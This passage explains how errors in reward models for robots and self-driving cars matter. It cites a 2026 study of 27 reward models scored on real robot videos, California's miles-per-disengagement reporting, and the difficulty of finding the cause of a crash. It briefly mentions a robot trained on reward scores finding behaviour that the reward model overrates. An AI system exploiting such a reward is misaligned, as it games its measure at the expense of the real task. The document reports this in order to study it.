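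How much these errors matter depends on what the robot does with the scores. Choosing the best of ten recorded attempts requires only a good ranking of those ten, but a robot that trains on the scores can find new behaviour that the reward model overrates. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,117 videos of real robots. The most accurate final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to select or filter recordings. Scores within an attempt tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task, and no model's output showed when the camera view needed to judge the task was missing.

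### What is public about deployed robots

There is little public evidence about the rewards used in deployed vehicles and robots. Tian and colleagues describe safety-critical failure data from autonomous driving as largely proprietary. Knox and colleagues reviewed rewards from research papers, and the videos in RoboArena and RoboValue come from evaluations that researchers set up.

In 2021, Knox and colleagues described California's requirement that companies testing driverless cars report the miles driven per disengagement. A disengagement occurs each time the autonomous mode is switched off or a safety driver takes over. A driver who takes over early lowers this figure but may prevent collisions, which would raise the miles driven per collision. Both safety figures divide distance by a count of one kind of bad event, and neither covers passenger comfort or most traffic laws.

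A car may hit something because its cameras missed an obstacle, because its planner did not find a safer path, or because its reward gave the obstacle too little weight. To tell these causes apart, an investigator would need to know what the car detected, which paths it considered and how it scored them.
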